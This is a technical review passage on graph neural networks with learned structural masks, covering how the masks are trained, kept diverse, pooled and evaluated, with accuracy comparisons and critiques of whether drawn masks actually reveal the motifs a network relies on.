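In their 2021 preprint, Cosmo and colleagues avoid fractional edges altogether. Their method, discrete randomized descent, works as follows:

1. Start with a small graph as the mask.
2. Sample an edit, which adds an edge, removes one or changes a node label.
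3. Estimate the loss with the edited mask.
4. Keep the edit if the estimated loss does not rise. Otherwise, restore the old mask.

The prediction head has ordinary continuous weights, so gradient descent can still train that part, while the masks need no derivative of the kernel.

The mask is an ordinary graph at every step, so it can be drawn without choosing a cut-off, and the drawing shows exactly what the network compares with its input. However, the rule also accepts edits that leave the loss unchanged, so a mask can pick up an edge that doesn't affect the predictions, and the drawing does not distinguish it from an edge that does.

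The search is also slow and can get stuck. With the seven atom labels of MUTAG, a six-node mask has 15 possible edge edits and 36 possible label changes, and each step tests one of them. Moving an edge takes two edits. If removing the edge raises the loss, the search rejects that edit and never reaches the second.

### A probability for every edge

The journal version of the same work replaces this search with gradient descent on probabilities. Each possible edge $e$ of a mask has a trainable probability $\theta_e$ of being present, independently of the others, and each node has a probability for every label. The mask is now a distribution over graphs. Its response is the average kernel value over that distribution:

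$$z_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{G \sim \mathcal{M}_i}\big[K(G, \mathcal{N}^r(v))\big].$$

The expected kernel value can have a slope with respect to the edge probabilities even when the kernel itself has no slope. Suppose a three-node mask has edge probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the input is a triangle, and the kernel counts three-node graphlets. The kernel value is 1 if all three mask edges are present and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$, and the slope with respect to the third probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Raising the third probability would therefore increase the expected response, and gradient descent can use this slope to adjust the probability.

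Computing the average exactly would require all 32,768 graphs for a six-node mask. Cosmo and colleagues use a form of importance sampling, a technique that estimates an average from samples drawn where they contribute most. They first find the mode, the most probable graph, which contains exactly the edges with $\theta_e > 0.5$. Then they draw a small set $S$ of graphs uniformly from the mode and its neighbours, the graphs that differ from it by one edge. For a mask with $n$ nodes, the estimate is

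$$z_i(v) \approx \frac{\binom{n}{2} + 1}{|S|} \sum_{G \in S} P(G)\, K(G, \mathcal{N}^r(v)).$$

The fraction corrects for drawing only some of the $\binom{n}{2}+1$ candidates (16 for a six-node mask). In the three-node example, the mode is a path with probability 0.504. Its neighbours are two single-edge graphs, with probabilities 0.056 and 0.126, and the triangle, with probability 0.216.

The slope for an edge comes from the same samples and depends mainly on how much the kernel value changes when that edge is flipped in the mode. Backpropagation gives the effect of the response on the loss, which is multiplied by the slope to get the gradient for $\theta_e$. For the labels, the method compares the kernel values under two label samples.

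The estimate leaves out every graph that differs from the mode by two or more edges. In the three-node example the error is small, because the four candidates have a total probability of 90.2%. But Cosmo and colleagues start training from edge probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 16 candidates for a six-node mask then have a total probability of 8% on average, and for a ten-node mask the total is below 0.01%. The formula therefore greatly underestimates the expected response early in training. It becomes accurate once the edge probabilities are near 0 or 1. If every edge of a six-node mask has a 99% probability of matching the mode, the candidates cover 99% of the distribution.

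At inference, the trained network uses only the mode, which makes predictions faster and deterministic. It also means that the network computes with the same graph that is drawn. With the fractional masks of Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, applying a cut-off makes the drawn graph differ from the one used in the computation.

The mask's responses during training and at inference match more closely as training moves its edge probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the three-node mask's probabilities stopped at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its response to a triangle would be 0.216 during training but 0 at inference, because inference uses the most probable graph, which is a path. The drawn mask would then be a poor guide to what the network had learned.

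Later papers combine discrete graphs with gradients in other ways. In *Are Graph Attention Networks Able to Model Structural Information?*, Noravesh, Haffari and colleagues (2025) keep the edge probabilities but sample with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces a random choice between categories with a smooth approximation. They train the masks first, then freeze them and use the masks' responses to guide a graph attention network.

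*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a straight-through estimator to generate input graphs rather than masks. The forward pass uses a binary adjacency matrix, while the backward pass treats it as the underlying matrix of probabilities. Applied to a mask, this technique would keep the edges binary throughout training, but it would still need a differentiable kernel.

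### Keeping masks apart

An ordinary classification loss does not require masks to differ. All the masks receive their gradients from the same examples, so several can learn the same pattern if it is especially common or useful. Lee and colleagues point out that, without a constraint, masks may all learn the most frequent pattern or close variants of it. Cosmo and colleagues observed that different masks can give similar responses at the same node. Duplicate masks waste parameters, and a reader looking at 16 drawings may see only a few distinct features.

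To discourage this, Cosmo and colleagues add a second loss. They first rescale each mask's responses over the nodes of an input so that they sum to 1:

$$P_i(v) = \frac{z_i(v)}{\sum_u z_i(u)}.$$

With $m$ masks, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{JSD}} = -H\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(P_i),$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when a distribution is more spread out. Apart from a constant, this is $-m$ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the divergence. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this one, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

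With two masks and a four-node input, the divergence is 0 if both masks respond equally to the first two nodes and not at all to the others. If one mask responds only to the first two nodes and the other only to the last two, the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum for two distributions. In tests on PROTEINS, accuracy rose when Cosmo and colleagues included this loss.

The loss depends on the masks' shapes only through where the masks respond. Identical masks always have a divergence of 0, so the loss discourages exact copies. But it also pushes apart two different masks that are useful at the same atoms, such as one for a nitro group and one for the bond that joins the group to a ring. The term $\sum_i H(P_i)$ favours masks that respond strongly at a few nodes over masks that respond everywhere, so part of the sharpness of a response map may come from the loss rather than from the chemistry.

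Lee and colleagues instead compare the masks with one another directly. Their penalty is the average kernel value over all pairs of masks:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} K(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{M}_j),$$

where $k$ is the number of masks. They tested it without class labels, training the masks to have high kernel values with the data and low values with one another. The data were 100 chains of triangles with coloured nodes. Each triangle had one colour pattern with probability 60% and a second pattern otherwise.

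| Masks | Penalty | Found common pattern | Found rarer pattern | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 82% | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | Yes | 72% | 66% | 44% |
| 3 | No | 88% | 44% | 32% |
| 3 | Yes | 76% | 80% | 62% |
| 4 | No | 98% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | Yes | 84% | 86% | 74% |

Two masks found both patterns in 12% of cases without the penalty and 44% with it. The penalty makes the common pattern slightly harder to find, since a mask near that pattern pushes the others away from it. Using more masks also helps, and with four masks the penalty raises the rate of finding both patterns by only eight percentage points.

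Noravesh and colleagues are less optimistic about adding masks. They argue that even a large number of masks does not solve the problem because many become highly correlated, but they report no measurements of this. They use the Jensen-Shannon loss.

### Whether training settles

Cosmo and colleagues checked in one small case whether training finds a suitable mask. They trained a network with a single mask to distinguish two triangles joined by an edge from two squares that share a side, a pair that the 1-WL test cannot separate. They limited the mask to three nodes in one run and four in another. Its mode was a triangle both times, so a mask can end up with fewer nodes than its limit. However, this was an easy problem because there were only two graphs, with one obvious difference between them.

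For real data, they tracked the entropy of the masks, which is high when many edge probabilities are near 0.5 and zero when every probability is 0 or 1. They trained networks with eight masks on one fold of MUTAG for 400 epochs, or passes through the training data. They repeated this 20 times for each of five sample sizes, from 1 to 50 graphs per estimate. The entropy fell to a low value at every sample size. The classification loss was nearly the same for all sizes of 2 or more, so they used 3 samples in their main experiments.

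Low entropy makes it reasonable to use the mode at inference, but it does not show that the mode is a good explanation. Some of the decline in entropy may come from the estimate itself. If a kernel gave every graph the same value, the true expected response would be constant, whatever the edge probabilities. The estimated response of a six-node mask would still rise about twelvefold as its candidates went from covering 8% of the distribution to covering 99%. So whenever a larger response lowers the loss, making edges more certain can lower it too, regardless of which edges they are.

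Cosmo and colleagues also visualized the mode at several points during training on MUTAG. The node labels settled before the edges, probably because labels affect the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel more. The loss fell on both the training and validation data. These results don't show whether separate runs arrive at the same masks, which matters more for interpretation than whether one run settles.

### Training and inference times

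Sampling graphs takes a lot of computation. A PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes on average, so a network with one layer and 16 masks makes about 620 kernel comparisons to predict its class. With three samples per mask, estimating the edge gradients takes about 1,870 comparisons, not counting the labels. Cosmo and colleagues identify this numerical gradient as the bottleneck in training.

They measured the best version of their network with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and compared it with GIN on the same graphics processor.

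| Dataset | Training epoch, Cosmo and colleagues (s) | Training epoch, GIN (s) | Prediction per graph, Cosmo and colleagues (ms) | Prediction per graph, GIN (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 10.0 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| PTC | 9.3 | 0.4 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| NCI1 | 83.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| PROTEINS | 111.9 | 1.6 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| IMDB | 36.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| ZINC | 225.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

An epoch takes 14 to 72 times as long as with GIN, with the largest slowdown on PROTEINS. The experiments allow up to 1,000 epochs, which at 112 seconds each would take about 31 hours for one fold of cross-validation. Trying several mask sizes and radii multiplies that time.

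Prediction takes much less computation than training because the network compares each neighbourhood with one fixed graph per mask. Prediction times are of the same order as GIN's, and on ZINC the network with masks is faster. For these measurements, Cosmo and colleagues wrote a version of the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel that runs on graphics processors, which partly explains why predictions are faster here than in the 2021 preprint. Slow training may be acceptable to someone who trains a model once and uses it many times, but it makes it much harder to repeat training runs, such as those needed to check whether the masks are stable.

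### Data that make training harder

Cosmo and colleagues acknowledge that with large label sets, the optimisation becomes harder and accuracy tends to fall. NCI1 has 37 node labels, so a six-node mask has 222 label probabilities to learn and only 15 edge probabilities. On this dataset their network scored 73.6%, compared with 78.6% for GIN and 79.3% for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel with a support vector machine. On PTC, which has 19 labels, the network beat GIN by 2.6 points. This is weak evidence that it works well with a medium-sized label set, because a simple baseline built on molecular fingerprints came within one point of it.

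Continuous node attributes, such as an atom's charge, cause a different problem. The method learns a probability for each label in a finite list, but the possible values of a continuous attribute can't be listed this way. Cosmo and colleagues say that the kernel would then have to be differentiable with respect to the attributes. This partly restores the restriction that edge probabilities were meant to remove, although the kernel could still treat the edges as discrete.

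Their third difficulty is social networks, where neighbourhoods overlap almost completely and they also expect structure to matter less. High-degree nodes also make some kernels slow to compute. The time needed to count graphlets with $k$ nodes grows with the maximum degree to the power $k-1$, so on the IMDB datasets they reduced the graphlet size from five nodes to three. The network's accuracy on IMDB-MULTI was still 47.9%, second only to a variant of GIN at 48.6%. Interpretability is affected more than accuracy, because a mask gives nearly the same response at every node of such a graph, so its response map cannot show where a pattern is.

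## From mask responses to a prediction

A structural mask gives one response per node, but the label belongs to the whole graph. The network therefore pools each mask's responses over the nodes, and the prediction head computes the class from the pooled numbers. Either step can make the prediction hard to interpret, even though the masks were meant to make it readable.

### Pooling

Take a triangle mask, walks of length 1 and neighbourhoods of radius 1. In the graph of two triangles joined by an edge, two nodes score 48 and four score 36. In a ring of ten nodes, every neighbourhood is a three-node path, so every node scores 24.

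| Pooling | Two joined triangles | Ring of ten nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 240 | 240 |
| Mean | 40 | 24 |
| Maximum | 48 | 24 |

Cosmo et al. and Feng et al. both sum the mask responses, but the sum is the same for a graph with two triangles and a ring with none, because the ring's ten weak matches add up to as much as the other graph's six stronger ones. The mean separates these two graphs but dilutes the response to a single motif in a large graph. The maximum keeps the best match but doesn't count matches, so three nitro groups may score the same as one. A graphlet kernel would avoid the problem here, since the ring would score 0 under the sum, the mean and the maximum.

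Feng and colleagues also pool the original node attributes and pass them to the head with the mask responses. For molecules, this gives the head the number of atoms of each element. A KerGNN can therefore base part of its prediction on the number of nitrogen atoms, and drawings of the masks would not show this.

XGKN, the network from *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, divides each mask response by the norm of all the responses to get $p_v$, then pools these values into their negative entropy, $\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. The pooled number is hard to interpret by itself because it is near 0 both when one response dominates and when the mask barely responds anywhere.

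### What a perceptron does to readable features

The simplest head is linear. With sum pooling, the score of class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_c = b_c + \sum_i W_{ic} \sum_v z_i(v) = b_c + \sum_v \Big(\sum_i W_{ic}\, z_i(v)\Big).$$

Each unit of mask $i$'s response adds $W_{ic}$ to the score of class $c$, whatever the input. The form on the right splits the score exactly over the nodes, so anyone can list which masks and neighbourhoods produced a prediction.

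The three founding networks use a multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead, which takes weighted sums, sets negative results to zero and takes weighted sums again. Suppose that one mask responds to nitro groups and another to amino groups, with pooled responses $z_1$ and $z_2$ of 0 or 1. An MLP can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1) - 0.5,$$

which is positive when exactly one of the groups is present. Both masks are perfectly clear as drawings. But there is no answer to whether a nitro group counts for or against the class, because that depends on the amino group.

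With two masks, a reader could still work out how the responses determine the scores. In the head that Cosmo and colleagues use, the hidden layer has one unit per mask. With 16 masks, the hidden units can be on or off in up to 65,536 combinations, each with its own set of weights from responses to scores. Researchers can still set one mask's response to zero and measure the change in the loss, but this gives the mask's effect only with the other responses unchanged.

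Some networks also put learned layers in front of the masks. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis pass the node attributes through a one-layer perceptron, which turns them into vectors of 16, 32 or 64 entries on the chemical and biological datasets. The attributes of a mask's nodes lie in the same learned space, so a reader can't simply label a node "carbon". *MoSE* applies an MLP to the responses at each node before pooling. It also groups masks by size and trains a gating network to choose which groups to use at each node, so it may compare different atoms in one molecule with different masks.

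### Stacked layers

In a stacked KerGNN whose first layer has 16 masks, each node of a second-layer mask carries 16 numbers, one response per first-layer mask. A six-node mask has 96 attribute values as well as its edges. A node in the drawing means something like "strong response to masks 3 and 7, weak response to mask 12". To interpret it, a reader must look up those masks and remember that a strong response may come from a large neighbourhood rather than a good match.

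An edge in a second-layer mask still corresponds to an edge in the input, such as a bond. But the nodes at its two ends represent whole neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhoods of bonded atoms overlap. Two linked nodes in a drawing can therefore both represent the same ring.

In the journal version of their paper, Cosmo and colleagues give each node a discrete label before the next layer. They sample one mask with probability proportional to the node's response to it, and use that mask's number as the label. A node with responses 48, 36 and 12 gets label 1 with probability 50%, label 2 with 37.5% and label 3 with 12.5%. The second-layer mask is then a graph of discrete labels, which is easier to draw than a graph of vectors. However, responses of 4, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities, so a node that matches no mask well still gets a label. Masks that produce large kernel values are also chosen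 more often.

Lee and colleagues state that the output of a stacked network is not interpretable, whereas the scores of a single layer still have meaning. Stacking layers sometimes improves performance, however. With one, two and three layers, KerGNN scored 74.3%, 76.3% and 80.5% on NCI1, but 62.1%, 55.0% and 54.1% on ENZYMES. In tests by Cosmo and colleagues on PROTEINS, networks with a radius of 1 needed more layers to perform well, while larger radii tended to make deeper networks worse. A larger radius in a single layer may therefore replace some depth, and the masks would then keep their original labels.

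### A linear head with masks assigned to classes

Proszewska and Siddharth (2024), in *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification*, argue that the MLP is unnecessary. Their classifier works in three steps:

1. Compare every neighbourhood with every mask, apply batch normalisation (which shifts and rescales each mask's responses), then apply ReLU.
2. Pool the results over the nodes, using one or more of the sum, mean and maximum.
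3. Multiply the pooled vector by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score per class.

The ReLU in step 1 can act as a threshold. If it set every response below 30 to 0 and subtracted 30 from the rest, the responses would sum to 0 for the ring of ten and 60 for the two joined triangles.

Each class gets an equal share of the masks. The weight from a mask to its own class starts at 1, and its weights to other classes start at −0.5. Training can change these weights, including their signs.

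To give the masks a reason to match their classes, Proszewska and Siddharth add a contrastive loss. For a graph of class $y$, let $Z_y$ hold the responses, at every node, of the masks assigned to $y$, and let $Z_{\neg y}$ hold those of all other masks. With $Z' = \exp(Z/\tau)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTR}} = -\log \frac{\max Z'_y}{\sum Z'_{\neg y} + \max Z'_y}.$$

- **$\max Z'_y$** is the strongest response of any mask of the correct class at any node. Increasing it lowers the loss, so at least one of these masks has to match some part of the graph well.
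- **$\sum Z'_{\neg y}$** adds up the responses of the other classes' masks at all nodes. Any response from them raises the loss.
- **$\tau$** is a positive temperature. A small value makes the largest responses dominate the sum.

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTR}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

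On a ten-node graph with one mask per class and $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.40 if the correct mask reaches 3 at its best node and the wrong mask gives 0 everywhere. The loss rises to 0.90 if the wrong mask also reaches 3 at one node. If the correct mask instead reaches 5 and the wrong mask stays at 0, the loss drops to 0.07. The loss also grows with graph size, because each zero response adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator. With 100 nodes instead of ten, the loss in the first case rises from 0.40 to 1.79.

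Unlike the diversity loss of Cosmo and colleagues, this loss uses the class labels. But because it takes the maximum over the masks, it rewards only one mask per graph. With eight masks per class, this term does not train the other seven to match anything or to differ from the best one. The design also assumes that every class has its own pattern. That is true of BA-2Motifs, but a molecule may be non-mutagenic simply because it lacks the groups that cause mutations.

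In a test on MUTAG with 16 six-node masks and ten random seeds, the choice of pooling functions made a significant difference and the contrastive loss helped. The starting values of $W$ had little effect on accuracy but a visible effect on the final weights. Even this linear head can take some effort to interpret, because $W$ has 96 entries with three pooling functions and two classes, and a mask's maximum can count for a class while its mean counts against it.

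### Four accurate models with different masks

For BA-2Motifs, where the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a five-node cycle, it is clear what the masks should look like. Proszewska and Siddharth trained four variants, each with two five-node masks and mean pooling:

| Kernel | Head | Contrastive loss | Masks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphlet | Linear | Yes | Match the motifs |
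| Random walk | Linear | Yes | Match the motifs |
| Random walk | MLP | Yes | Less fitting |
| Random walk | Linear | No | Less fitting |

All four reached 98% to 100% accuracy. In their proposed models, each mask also ended with a positive weight to its own class and a negative weight to the other, so a reader could follow the whole decision from drawings of the two masks and their four weights.

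High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a mask shows the cause of the label. A house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five, so graphs with a house tend to contain more walks and produce higher responses from almost any unlabelled mask. A consistent difference in response is enough for the head to separate the classes, so improving the mask further does little to reduce the classification loss.

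This small experiment is part of a short workshop paper that shows one pair of masks for each variant, and the judgement that some fit less well comes from looking at the drawings. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, by the same two researchers, later measured the fit by counting the edits that separate each true motif from the nearest mask, then rescaling the result so that 1 is a perfect match. On BA-2Motifs, GKNN had an accuracy of 99.2% and a mask score of 0.80, while KerGNN had 99.4% and 0.68.

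These scores also weaken the case for the linear head. GKNN has an MLP head, yet its masks fit at least as well as those of XGKN, which has a single linear layer and scored 0.77 (standard deviation 0.13). A linear head shows how the network combines its masks, but it doesn't guarantee better masks.

### Accuracy against message passing

The results below are percentages with standard deviations, taken from papers published between 2020 and 2024 that follow the same ten-fold evaluation procedure. The figures for GIN and GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, come from Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis.

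| Model | MUTAG | NCI1 | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.7 ± 6.7 | 80.0 ± 1.4 | 73.3 ± 4.0 | 75.6 ± 2.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 83.6 ± 9.6 | 76.0 ± 1.8 | 73.0 ± 4.5 | 73.9 ± 1.7 |
| Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, best walk length | 89.2 ± 4.3 | 73.9 ± 1.3 | 74.7 ± 3.3 | 71.9 ± 2.5 |
| KerGNN, one layer | – | 74.3 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 3.5 | 70.5 ± 1.6 |
| KerGNN, two layers, weighted kernel | – | 82.8 ± 1.8 | 76.1 ± 4.1 | 75.1 ± 2.3 |
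| Proszewska and Siddharth, random walk | – | – | 74.0 ± 4.5 | 62.8 ± 2.2 |

On PROTEINS, all the models are within three points of one another, which is less than most of the standard deviations. On MUTAG, the 4.5-point lead over GIN amounts to less than one molecule per test fold.

NCI1 and COLLAB are larger and more informative. Networks with a single layer of masks trail GIN by about 6 points on NCI1 and by about 4 to 13 points on COLLAB. KerGNN closes the gap by adding a second layer and a trainable kernel weight for each pair of an input node and a mask node. Neither addition appears in a drawing of a first-layer mask, so the most accurate version on these datasets is harder to read.

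Proszewska and Siddharth describe their method's accuracy as state of the art. That is fair on PROTEINS, and on IMDB-MULTI its 51.8% is slightly above the 51.6% of one-layer KerGNN, but on COLLAB it is almost eight points below KerGNN. Their version with discrete masks is even less accurate, with 59.1% on COLLAB and 22.1% on the six classes of ENZYMES, which they attribute to unstable training.

Cosmo and colleagues compared models on ZINC, where the task is to predict a number. Their network had a mean absolute error of 0.364, against 0.381 for GIN, 0.547 for the network of Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis and 0.568 for KerGNN. The lead over GIN is about two standard errors. They ignored the dataset's bond types, so a model that used all the data could reach a lower error.

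### One model, several accuracies

Published figures for the same model can differ by more than the gaps between models. These are the MUTAG results in four papers:

| Model | Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis | Cosmo and colleagues | *MoSE* | *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.7 ± 6.7 | 78.1 ± 2.9 | 84.7 ± 6.7 | 81.5 ± 9.8 |
| Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis | 89.2 ± 4.3 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 88.1 ± 4.8 | – |
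| KerGNN | – | 82.4 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 6.0 |
| GKNN | – | 85.7 ± 2.7 | 85.7 ± 2.8 | 75.7 ± 6.9 |

The spreads are not comparable either. Cosmo and colleagues report standard errors, which for ten folds are about a third of the standard deviation, so their ± 2.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 8.5. *MoSE* prints nearly the same figures for GKNN but labels them standard deviations, which makes the network look more stable than it is. The ± 0.9 for KerGNN is also hard to believe, because with about 18 molecules per fold, nearly every fold would need to have the same number of errors.

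When Cosmo and colleagues reran other models, GIN fell by 6.6 points and the network of Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis by 6.7, so the gap between the two hardly changed. This suggests that the evaluation procedure, rather than poor tuning of the competing models, caused most of the drop, and that comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers.

Sometimes the ranking changes too. GKNN leads this group in its own paper but comes last in the 2026 comparison, ten points lower. KerGNN's best result on NCI1 is 82.8% in its own paper and 74.2% in the rerun by Cosmo and colleagues. On ENZYMES, Proszewska and Siddharth report 29.3% for GKNN, while *MoSE* reports 59.0%. This 30-point difference is very unlikely to come from random variation and may reflect how hard the discrete masks are to train.

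### Newer results

*MoSE* (2025) reports the highest accuracies among these mask models, with 92.7 ± 2.5 on MUTAG, 83.7 ± 1.7 on NCI1 and 78.6 ± 4.4 on PROTEINS. The best message-passing network in its comparison is a graph attention network on all three, with 86.4, 82.4 and 76.8, so the lead is small on the two larger datasets. On NCI1, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis had already reported 84.8 ± 2.5 for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel with a support vector machine, which learns no masks, although Feng and colleagues measured only 79.5 for the same method. MoSE also has the gating network and the extra MLPs described above, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a readable network can do.

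XGKN (2026) is a better test of that, because it makes its final prediction with one linear layer after batch normalisation. It scored 84.2 ± 6.9 on MUTAG and 74.5 ± 2.1 on PROTEINS, compared with 81.5 ± 9.8 and 75.4 ± 4.1 for GIN in the same experiments. The linear head did not measurably reduce accuracy on these two datasets. But the comparison does not include NCI1 and COLLAB, where single-layer masks had been clearly less accurate than message passing.

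## What the learned masks show on planted patterns and on molecules

As the BA-2Motifs results showed, an accurate network can have poorly fitting masks, so researchers also inspect the masks themselves. Suppose that a mask trained on MUTAG looks like a ring of carbon atoms. A reader might draw any of three conclusions:

- The mask resembles a benzene ring.
- The network relies on this mask to predict mutagenicity.
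- Carbon rings make a compound mutagenic.

Comparing the drawing with a known pattern is enough to support the claim that the two look alike. To show that the network relies on the pattern, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the mask and measuring how the predictions change. The claim about mutations is about chemistry, so inspecting a network cannot establish it. Most published experiments test only resemblance, and most researchers judge it by eye.

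### Two triangles where the motif had four

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis generated their own graphs for this test, so they knew which pattern determined the label. They made five datasets of 1,000 graphs, one for each motif: a caveman graph (a set of small cliques), a cycle, a grid, a ladder and a star. Each pair of examples started from one random graph with 100 to 200 nodes, in which any two nodes had a 10% chance of sharing an edge. They added the motif to this graph to make the positive example, and a random subgraph with as many nodes and edges as the motif to make the negative one. Each added node had a 5% chance of being linked to each original node.

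They then trained a network on each dataset, with eight six-node masks, no node attributes and walks of up to three steps. The paper shows two masks per dataset.

| Motif | What the two masks have in common with it |
|---|---|
| Caveman graph, with four triangles | Two triangles in each mask |
| Cycle | Some long cycles |
| Grid | Cycles of four nodes |
| Ladder | Cycles of four nodes |
| Star | Some nodes more central than others |

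Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis say only that masks and motifs "share some similar properties", which is fair. A six-node mask is too small to reproduce the caveman graph, whose four separate triangles need twelve nodes.

Even these similarities are weak evidence, since many small graphs have them by chance. The ten masks in the paper have about seven edges each. A random graph with six nodes and seven edges contains 1.5 triangles and 1.2 four-node cycles on average. Some of its nodes always have more edges than others, because 14 edge ends do not divide evenly among six nodes.

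The network's design is a bigger problem. It compares whole graphs without attributes, so each response is the product of two walk counts, one for the mask and one for the input. Eight masks and four walk lengths (0 to 3) give 32 features, but these contain only four numbers about the input, its walk counts at each length. Almost any other set of masks would give the same four numbers on a different scale, and the prediction head could correct for the scale. The classification loss therefore does little to make a mask look like the motif.

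One reviewer of the 2020 paper suggested counting the shared structures instead of judging them by eye, and another asked to see masks from real datasets. The published paper reports accuracy on ten real datasets but shows masks only for the synthetic datasets.

### Maps that locate the motif

Cosmo and colleagues used the same design with their own network in the 2024 version of their paper. Their five motifs were a ring, a wheel, a grid, a ladder and a group of cliques. Each dataset had 2,000 graphs of 30 to 50 nodes, half containing the motif and half containing a random subgraph with the same number of nodes and edges. They trained a network with eight masks on 90% of the graphs and kept the rest for testing.

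For each motif, the mask with the strongest response is much closer to the motif than the 2020 masks were, with only a few missing or misplaced edges, for example in the ring and the wheel. In a sample graph, the nodes with the highest response to the mask lie on the motif. Wang and colleagues report a similar match for four masks in their network.

Each control graph has the same background and the same number of added nodes and edges as the graph it is paired with, so the network cannot tell them apart by counting those. It could still use how the added edges are distributed. A ring of eight nodes has 32 two-step walks, while a random subgraph with eight nodes and eight edges averages 41 because some of its nodes have more links than others. A network could separate many pairs this way without detecting a closed ring, so the shape of the mask is better evidence of ring detection than accuracy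 would be.

The response maps add further evidence, most convincingly for the ring. If the background has 40 nodes and the ring has eight, a ring node has 2.8 links on average, compared with 4.1 for a background node, so a high number of links cannot explain a strong response on the ring. It could explain a strong response in the clique dataset, because cliques are dense and many masks respond strongly to dense neighbourhoods.

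The motif was also easier to isolate here than in the 2020 datasets. Cosmo and colleagues linked each motif node to each background node with probability 0.02, so a motif node had about one outside link at most, compared with between five and ten in the 2020 datasets. A neighbourhood centred on a motif node therefore consisted mostly of the motif. This is a reasonable model of a chemical group, which usually attaches to the rest of the molecule by one or two bonds, but a poor model of a pattern in a social network.

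### Rings and chains in real data

Feng and colleagues visualized masks from KerGNNs trained on MUTAG and on REDDIT-BINARY. Most of the MUTAG masks contain rings, and some contain small rings joined together, like the fused carbon rings in many MUTAG molecules. The rings do not always have six nodes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to their limit of eight nodes per mask. That limit excludes two fused six-membered rings, which need ten nodes, but a single six-membered ring would fit.

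Walk counts may also explain this. Without labels, rings of five, six and seven nodes have $5 \times 2^p$, $6 \times 2^p$ and $7 \times 2^p$ walks of length $p$. Their responses differ only by a constant factor, so training is unlikely to favour six-node rings. KerGNN's one-hop neighbourhoods are also too small to contain a whole benzene ring.

Feng and colleagues then draw a chemical conclusion, writing that the masks indicate "the importance of carbon rings in the mutagenic effect". But they also note that most MUTAG molecules contain six-carbon rings. If nearly every molecule has such a ring, its presence cannot distinguish the mutagenic compounds from the others, although the number or arrangement of rings might.

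A mask may show only what is common in the data, like the masks that Lee and colleagues trained without class labels. KerGNN used the labels, but a network that only summarised MUTAG would probably learn rings too.

*Self-supervision meets kernel graph neural models* (Dan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents SWAG, a network that can learn its masks before it uses any class labels. For each training graph, the method generates a second version that keeps the large-scale structure but resamples the individual edges. The network learns to give both versions similar representations, and a classifier is then fitted using the labels.

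They drew four randomly chosen masks for each of two datasets. The PROTEINS masks often contain rings of three or four nodes, while the REDDIT-BINARY masks are more like chains, and two are chains of five nodes. Choosing at random avoids favouring the best-looking masks, and the difference between the datasets suggests the masks reflect the data. But Feng and colleagues describe the typical local structure of REDDIT-BINARY as a star, with many nodes linked to one hub. A five-node chain has no hub, so it is unclear what these masks represent.

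An edge in a SWAG mask can also match two nodes with no edge between them, because SWAG replaces the input's adjacency matrix with a diffusion matrix. The entries of this matrix measure how strongly two nodes are connected through walks of several lengths. With Dan and colleagues' settings and three diffusion steps, the entry for the two ends of a three-node path is about a third as large as the entry for two linked nodes. A triangle in a PROTEINS mask therefore doesn't necessarily represent three parts of a protein that all touch one another.

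Noravesh and colleagues, who trained masks on molecules in 2025, provide the newest drawings. These show masks of five to eight nodes from QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules with known physical properties, and a few from ZINC. The training target was a numerical property rather than a class. The researchers do not test what any mask contributes to a prediction.

That contribution would also be indirect, because the mask responses only guide the attention weights between atoms. The network predicts the dipole moment of QM9 molecules with a mean error of 0.162 debye, compared with 0.204 for the baseline. But the two models differ in their whole architecture, so the masks may not have contributed to the improvement.

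### How researchers choose the masks they show

| Network | Data | Masks shown | How chosen | Evidence besides the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis | Planted motifs | 2 of 8 per dataset | Not stated | None |
| Cosmo and colleagues | Planted motifs | 1 of 8 per dataset | Strongest response | Response maps |
| Cosmo and colleagues | MUTAG | 4 of 16 | Largest effect on the loss | Response maps, removal of masks, second training run |
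| Feng and colleagues | MUTAG, REDDIT-BINARY | Several | Not stated | Response maps |
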